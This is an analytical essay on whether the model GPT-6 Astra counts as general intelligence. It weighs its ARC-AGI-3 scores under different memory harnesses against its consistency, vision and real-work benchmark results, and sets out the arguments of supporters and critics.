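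Astra did this partly by keeping notes on each game in a compact shorthand of its own. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for an ordered series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. These are explicit symbols of the kind Newell and Simon thought intelligence required, although no programmer chose them.

### What the harness remembers

ARC Prize also published a much lower score for Astra, 62.7%, from a different harness. In its standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compresses a long history so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

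| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When the software preserved its reasoning, Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning setting. With only its notes, it generally did better the more it reasoned, presumably because it kept having to work out the game again. In the bottom row, the model does no private reasoning and so has little to preserve, which means the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% must come mainly from a fuller record of what had already happened. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with its reasoning preserved.

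Astra mostly lacked memory in the standard harness, since the same model could explore and plan very well once it had a better record. The 99.9% figure is the fairer one to compare with people, because the testers remembered their earlier moves without writing them down. Someone who could recall earlier turns only from a page of notes would also play badly. The standard harness does have the advantage of treating every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with notes alone.

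However, this is memory for a single game, and it doesn't fill the gap that Hendrycks and colleagues found when they gave GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* gives better evidence on that. Over ten playthroughs of a board game, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially from one playthrough to the next. They have yet to show that they can do this over months of work, as a new employee does.

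### Still puzzles and moving games

By November several companies had models that could play the games almost perfectly. Some other models scored below 10% on them, although they did well on the older ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In ARC-AGI-1 the solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid changing according to a hidden rule, and applies the rule to a new grid. These scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

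| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 97.72% |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, July) | 97.5% | 7.78% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 2.55% |

The last three models can find a rule when someone gives them the right examples, but they do badly when they have to produce the examples themselves by deciding what to try next. One ability can therefore be a poor guide to another, even when both tests have the same designers and use similar coloured squares.

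The harness may explain part of the gap, though. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, and it seems to include scores from different harnesses. MindStudio, a software company, reports that an earlier OpenAI model, evidently GPT-5.6, improved its score from about 7.8% to about 38% when the harness retained its reasoning. If so, GPT-5.6 was a much better player than the table suggests, but still far behind its successor.

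ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the games, before any model had done well on them, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small, the same action always has the same effect in the same situation, and each has a definite goal. A job such as running a hotel has none of these simplifying features.

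### Easy questions, sixteen times over

A machine that replaces a receptionist also has to get simple things right nearly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

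Kelly and colleagues began with embarrassing failures that people had posted on social media, and sorted them into 23 simple skills. They then built the exam in stages:

1. They wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person.
2. They wrote four variants of each question, changing details such as names or the layout of a picture but not the logic. Each variant also had to defeat at least one model. This gave 315 families of five.
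3. Four people answered each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Kelly and colleagues dropped 64 families in which fewer than three of the four were right.
4. They checked the rest for ambiguity and wrong answers, and dropped another 115.
5. They removed one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four, or 544 questions.

They then put every question to 18 models six times, without tools. For each family, they estimated the chance that a model would succeed every time if it tried each of the four questions four times:

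$$\text{family score} = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of correct answers in six tries at question $j$, and $\binom{c_j}{4}$ is the number of ways to choose four of them. There are 15 ways to choose four tries from six, so the fraction is 15/15, or 1, if all six were correct. With one mistake it is 5/15, with two it is 1/15, and with three or more it is zero. The formula multiplies the fractions for the four questions together, so a single mistake in 24 tries cuts the family's score from 1 to 1/3.

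The best models almost always solved at least one question in every family, but differed considerably in how often they solved all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and Claude Opus 5.5 on 91.2%, a gap of 6.6 percentage points. When all sixteen had to be right, the gap grew to 29.4 points, with average family scores of 92.4% and 63.0%.

Small error rates add up quickly over sixteen tries, but the models did much better than simple arithmetic would predict. If every try had the same independent chance of success, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all sixteen right 70% of the time (0.978^16) and Claude Opus 5.5 only 23% of the time (0.912^16). One can find out where the difference comes from by taking the measured chance of succeeding four times on one question and assuming independence only between the four questions:

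| Model | Single try | All 16, if every try were independent | All 16, if only the four questions were independent | All 16, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1% | 14% | 25.6% |

For the four stronger models, nearly all of the difference appears between the second and third columns of percentages. Their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Getting the same question wrong all six times spoils only one family, while six mistakes spread across different questions could spoil six. The last step adds only a few points, because a model that fails one question in a family often answers the other three correctly. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the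 same variant, but the models had hardly any trouble with the other three questions.

Consistent mistakes have mixed practical consequences. If a company uses a model to copy figures from scanned invoices, and the model's mistakes always occur on the same awkward layout, someone can find that layout in advance and handle those invoices by hand. But asking the model again won't catch the mistakes. Giving GPT-6.2 Astra four tries at each question instead of one raised its chance of being right at least once only from 97.8% to 97.9%.

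The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable. A person answering once was right 90.8% of the time on the original questions that survived the checks, less often than the best models. If people's mistakes were independent, they would get all sixteen right about 21% of the time. The true figure is surely higher, but it would be hard to measure because anyone who saw the same question four times would remember the answer.

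### Where the mistakes are

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and attributed 73% of them to vision. The models most often misjudged a position or direction in a picture, or miscounted objects. In another 8%, as with the altered surgeon riddle, the model gave the familiar answer and overlooked the changed detail. Labels from a second model gave nearly the same share of visual errors, but no person checked the labels systematically.

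Reasoning at length did little to improve Gemini 4 Carbon's performance on pictures. Its chance of getting all sixteen right rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, compared with a rise from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbol puzzles. Longer reasoning can correct an arithmetic slip, but it can't recover an object the model failed to see.

People and models found different skills hard. Across 19 of the skills, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, which the models found hard. This resembles Moravec's paradox but is not a fair test of it, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. They may have had to write trickier logic questions to make a model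 fail, which people would then also get wrong, whereas a simple picture was enough to make a model miscount.

The same selection limits the main results. A model with a 2% error rate on questions chosen because models fail them should make fewer mistakes on ordinary ones. The exam also tests little common sense. Only four of the 136 families cover everyday physical knowledge, and three cover implied meaning, such as sarcasm. Success or failure in so few families is weak evidence about either ability.

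### Looking more than once

Two studies of vision found larger gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a benchmark of tasks that nobody can do at a glance. One task is to follow a rope through a tangle and list the labels it passes, and another is to count the separate loops in a heap of string. People solve these by moving their eyes along the rope or returning to a part they are unsure of. A typical language model receives the picture once, as a fixed series of tokens, and must reason from that.

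Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 questions and took about half a minute on each. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. The models undercounted more as scenes became more crowded. They usually went wrong within the first step or two when tracing a path in order, and never completed one exactly. Some models answered "none" almost every time they were asked to spot differences between two panels.

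Zhang and colleagues then let three models write and run their own image-processing code. Claude Fable 5 improved from 3 correct answers to 43, or 50.6%, taking about 14 minutes and costing $7.63 per question. The remaining failures show how one weak ability can limit the others. In one case, a program mistook a shadowed hedge for a path through a maze. The model drew the false route on an image, looked at the result, and accepted it. Writing code helped the model compensate for its poor vision, but it still couldn't see well enough to notice the program's mistake.

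All these scores are from July, before GPT-6 Astra, and are probably out of date. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, give some idea of how much has changed. They assembled 2,876 questions about pictures and kept only those that three people had each answered correctly. Tracing lines was again one of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, solved 28% of those questions within three tries, while GPT-6 Astra solved 84%.

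Astra still solved only 65.6% of the whole set and 27.5% of the counting questions, even though one success in three tries was enough. Its errors on other questions are often easy to understand. For example, a speech bubble in one picture contains the misspelled word "cirto", which Astra read all three times as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", a word that fits the bubble better. This is the same kind of error as the one with the surgeon riddle, but in reading an image.

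Some of the counting questions are "easy" only in a loose sense. One requires counting the rings that are exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. The question was included only because all three people who tried it succeeded, and they could zoom in. It must therefore be possible, but most people would find it tedious and some would lose their place. Su and colleagues also removed questions that the models found too easy. Their figures therefore describe the harder everyday visual tasks, and a model that fails three quarters of these counting questions may still be able to count the chairs in a dining room.

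Models show the same inconsistency with specialists' images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) covers 161 tasks with scientific images and lets models use code and image tools. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of the tasks (64%) correctly in all three attempts. Inspecting the image more often did not guarantee a better score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol, but their scores were nearly equal.

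### Work without an answer key

Players in ARC-AGI-3 learn when a level is over. Most office work has no such signal, and the person who assigns it often doesn't say what a good result would look like. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles this better than its earlier models. According to the company, Astra uses context to fill routine gaps, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before making any consequential decision. An assistant planning dinner for a guest who may be allergic to peanuts needs to do the same. However, this description comes from Astra's developer, which also chose the examples used to illustrate it.

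Current systems look less capable in outside tests. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) consists of 200 tasks from ten industries. A model receives project files, such as architectural drawings or clinical scans, and must produce a report, spreadsheet or other work that a client could use. Each task has about 70 weighted criteria based on expert judgement. The headline score leaves out the basic checks and counts only the harder criteria. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 57%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 54%.

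A score of 57% reflects how well the model's work met the experts' criteria, not how many jobs it finished. A report could meet most of its criteria and still be useless because of one wrong measurement, or miss nearly half of them and be a decent first draft. The tasks also depend heavily on reading complicated pictures, so the scores may understate how well models handle ordinary documents. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, grades the work using the experts' criteria.

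Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models some of its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two top models on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

This is close to Nilsson's employment test, with the great advantage that the people judging the work wanted it done. But it covers only one small employer with high standards and an unusual line of business, and a model that fails there might do acceptable work for an insurance office. Even so, a workplace whose staff spend their days reading papers, analysing data and writing reports should suit a language model as well as any, so the result counts against the idea that these models could already do most desk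 jobs unaided.

### What GPT-6 Astra itself has done

People who argue about whether "AI" is now general often combine the achievements of several systems. The AGI Society warned against this in its September comparison. OpenAI says that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the company's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, and that Astra wrote the proof in formal language and checked it. The proof shows what OpenAI can build, but it is not evidence that Astra could have found it.

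The comparison checked Astra against tests for general intelligence that researchers had proposed over some seventy years. Astra had taken ARC-AGI-3 and a range of benchmarks for mathematics, programming and professional work. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. The AGI Society noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on various other proposed aspects of intelligence.

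Some of the proposed tests were not designed for language models. In the Wozniak coffee test, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which Astra can't attempt without a body. Other tests don't require a body but would take a lot of organizing. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, proposed a set of ten very different tasks and said success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

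The available results give at least a partial profile of this one model. The first two benchmarks listed below the games cover research-level mathematics and the everyday questions of *Humanity's First Exam*. OSWorld tests computer use. OpenAI supplied the figures for mathematics and OSWorld.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% |
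| *Humanity's First Exam*, single try | 96.8% |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, all 16 tries | 83.4% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
| HumanSightBench, best of three tries | 65.6% |
| VIALS-AA, all three tries correct | 63% |
| HumanSightBench, counting only | 27.5% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because each depends on how hard the questions are. Even so, the abilities are clearly uneven. Very few people could do any of the mathematics, while three ordinary people answered all the counting questions.

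### The argument over whether they are general

Those who think general AI has arrived rely mostly on the strongest results in this profile. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed, using the same network that writes programs and answers questions about coffee mugs. In the days of Deep Blue, people had to build a separate system for each task. Supporters can add that Astra does better than individual people on a single try at *Humanity's First Exam*, and that making mistakes has never been a reason to deny that a person has general intelligence.

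Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* presents a moderate version of this view. Forrester expects AGI to develop in four stages and thinks the first has begun, partly because ARC-AGI-3 went from seemingly impossible to solved within six months. At this stage a system can carry out related tasks over several days and notice gaps in its own knowledge, though it can't reliably fill them. Forrester had already published this description as a forecast, so it did not invent the standard to fit Astra. But the description also says that the system works in a specific domain under close supervision. AGI may well be here by that standard, though the system described sounds much more like a capable narrow system than a machine that matches people across most cognitive tasks.

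OpenAI's president, Brockman, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both declared that AGI had arrived. But according to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI did not use the term when it announced Astra on its official account, and listed benchmark results.

The critics object to drawing such a large conclusion from these results. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficiency in adapting, which are only part of human intelligence. Walsh doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because the "general" in the name rules one out. Rebecca Johnson, another critic, said the hype "moves far too quickly from performance on particular tests" to talk of an AGI era. Both objections would still apply if Astra had a perfect score on every benchmark so far.

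The stronger evidence for the critics comes from tests of consistency, vision and work. Epoch's trial is a particular problem for anyone who defines AGI by economic value, because the employer would not have been satisfied. Supporters can reply that the models' poor vision matters little for jobs that consist of text, and that blindness doesn't make a person less intelligent. That is a fair response to HumanSightBench, but a weaker one to Epoch's trial unless the failures there were mainly visual. It also doesn't help in offices where much of the information arrives as scans, charts and screenshots.

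The two sides also disagree about what to test. Supporters usually test the whole system, including its preserved reasoning and tools, while some critics want to test the model without that help. On ARC-AGI-3, this choice changed the score by 37 percentage points, more than the gap between many generations of models. I think supporters have the better case, as long as they apply the rule consistently. If they credit the system with memory supplied by the software around the model, they should also count the system's failures, including when the model runs a faulty program, checks the result and misses the error.
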